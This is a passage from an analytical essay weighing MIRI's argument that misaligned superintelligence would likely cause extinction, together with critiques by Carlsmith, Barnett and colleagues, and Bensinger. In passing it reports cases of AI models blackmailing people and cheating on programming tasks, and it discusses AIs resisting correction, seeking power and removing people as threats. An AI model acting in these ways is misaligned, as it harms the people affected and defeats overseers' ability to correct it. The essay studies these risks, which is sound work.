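and an aversion to deceiving people worth 5 points is enough to stop it. At 95% the attempt is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and the same aversion fails. In this picture an AI with odd wants can be safe for years and become unsafe without any change in what it wants, simply because success gets easier. That is the divergence claim again, reached without a word about contraception, and it fits METR's judgement that the low risk from today's models owes more to their limits than to their goals.

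Carlsmith worries that an AI forbidden to lie will find a way to gain power without lying, and that a prohibition too strong to be overridden would make the AI too timid to be useful. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He calls relying on superintelligent machines with alien drives "an extremely scary situation", and hopes that moderately capable AIs, which people can still watch and restrict, will help find a better method first. He disagrees with MIRI much more about how we might get to superintelligence than about how dangerous such machines would be.

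Carlsmith has a sound complaint about the burden of proof. MIRI has argued that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but it has not argued in similar detail that a slightly wrong version of obedience leads to a coup. MIRI's failed search for a formula for obedience is some evidence that obedience is hard. Carlsmith thinks, however, that the search concentrated too much on agents that maximise one fixed measure, and that a willingness to accept correction will be more like a rule about one's own actions. People can keep promises even when it disadvantages them without being confused, and an AI might be built on similar lines. Nobody has yet shown that such a rule would hold in a system clever enough to find its loopholes.

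### Can evidence count against the case?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object to the method as well as the conclusion. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they describe the book's central chapter as an 800-word dialogue between aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and "effectively zero" research on real systems. They think a theory about the results of present training methods should make predictions about present systems. They argue that if it predicts only how a future superintelligence will behave, nobody can test it in time, and they compare such a theory to theology.

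Barnett and colleagues also reject the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do give. The supplement page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists cases in which AIs misbehaved, including one model that blackmailed people, another that cheated on programming tasks, and a third that praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human. They are right that these cases do not support the claim that an AI's wants will be unrecognisably strange, but a very powerful AI with familiar human vices would still be dangerous.

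Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendly talk reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker could have many motives, including poisoning people, but it would be absurd to suspect a plot without evidence. This comparison assumes some of what is in dispute. We trust the coworker because we know a great deal about people, and because most poisoners don't want to be caught. Nobody knows that much about trained networks, though people learn more with every year of ordinary use.

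In 2022 Soares tried to answer the charge of unfalsifiability in advance by naming evidence that could change his view. Some of it was thresholds of ability, which he left unspecified and expected to recognize only when he saw them. He also said that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and that a full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would change his mind completely, though too late to act on it. He said beforehand that a language model's skill at moral questions would not count, which is better practice than explaining it away afterwards. But none of this gives anyone else a prediction to check in time to act on it.

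Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their view in response to evidence at least once. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call the finding that a narrow fault in training spreads to other behaviour "a positive update, albeit a minor one", since good behaviour might spread in the same way. They expect this to make weak AIs more useful than they had thought, but not to help much once AIs are capable enough to be dangerous.

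The charge of unfalsifiability fits some of the five claims and not others. The mismatch claim made a testable prediction, and CoinRun bore it out. The proxy claim is also testable but has done less well, because researchers could have named most of the proxies found so far in advance. The jump claim is partly testable, and AI progress so far has been a steep climb rather than a sudden leap. The loss claim describes what happens after an AI has decisive power, so no experiment before then can settle it. Barnett and colleagues take the opposite view, that the usual cycle of release, failure and repair will keep working when AIs can resist repair, but no one can test that in advance either. In *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reader who shares their optimism points out that an unfalsifiable argument isn't necessarily wrong, and that much of the disagreement comes from people's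 different starting assumptions.

Their attack on the idea of a single try does more damage to MIRI's case, because without the evolution analogy the case depends mostly on that idea. They point out that there is a long stretch between a system that can't resist control at all and one that can defeat everybody. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off and it couldn't take over the world. If AIs spend years in that range, people will see failures and correct them, as they did while language models became more obedient with each release. This weakens MIRI's argument but doesn't refute it, because at some point a group of AIs will be able to win for the first time, and the lessons from earlier failures will help only if the decisive situation resembles the earlier ones. In item 12, Yudkowsky warns that a problem can come back at a higher level of ability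 after a patch appeared to fix it.

### The analogy accepted, discounted or dropped

How much of MIRI's case stands depends on how much weight a reader gives the evolution analogy. A reader who *accepts* it thinks natural selection and gradient descent share whatever made humans indifferent to their genes. One who *discounts* it treats humans as one imperfect parallel among several, alongside dogs, children and trained networks. One who *drops* it gives it no weight.

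| Conclusion | Accepted | Discounted | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training need not instil its target | Established | Established | Established by experiment |
| A mismatch is likely in powerful AI | Fairly strong | Open | Open |
| Its wants will be odd and unforeseeable | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak |
| Goals and target come apart as options grow | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Abilities leap suddenly and leave alignment behind | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
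| A wide miss plus decisive power leaves little of value | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Extinction is more than 90% likely | Unsupported alone | Unsupported | Unsupported |

For a reader who accepts it, the analogy is most useful as evidence of how *likely* a mismatch is. But a single case moved an undecided person only to about 80%, even with generous invented inputs. This reader also has to accept the reassuring evidence that people who ignore their training target have so far coexisted with it for a long time.

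For a reader who discounts the evolution analogy, the human case is mainly useful as a reason to study what happens when a mind gains options that its training never included. Evidence on how often that goes wrong has to come from elsewhere. This is close to Carlsmith's position and to that of *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which partly agrees with MIRI's conclusion but says people should still avoid bad arguments for it. Of the three readings, this one fits the evidence best.

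Dropping the analogy changes little, because evidence from trained systems now supports the mismatch claim directly and partly supports the divergence claim. What remains is roughly the case Bensinger made in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He imagines picking a written plan at random, with a preference for shorter ones, from those that would achieve some enormous feat, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He argues that almost any such plan would involve gathering resources and removing threats, and that people are both. On this argument, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, whatever the machine is like inside. He adds that complicated new software nearly always fails in ways its makers did not foresee, and that secure software has generally lagged far behind insecure software.

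The argument about plans holds for plans picked at random, but nobody picks plans that way. Bensinger needs the further premise that present methods produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of very clever people. Belrose and Pope's objection applies here too, since training heavily favours some results over others and much of the training data is human writing. Bensinger replies that a system can imitate people without being much like a person, as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. That is true, but it leaves the likelihood of such a system about where the many-goals argument left it.

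That falls well short of MIRI's figure of more than 90%. Suppose extinction requires four things: the AI's goals are badly wrong, it gets the power to act on them, nobody manages to correct it, and the world it prefers has no room for people. If each has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of extinction is 0.9^4, or about 66%. To reach 90% overall, each would need a chance of about 97.4%. MIRI would set up the calculation the other way. Bensinger quotes a listener who noticed that one of Yudkowsky's interviewers treated extinction as the outcome that requires every step to happen, while Yudkowsky treated survival that way. If survival requires four separate successes, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 1 in 16, and the probability of extinction is about 94%. All these inputs are invented, and the gap between 66% and 94% comes from which outcome is assumed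 to require every step.
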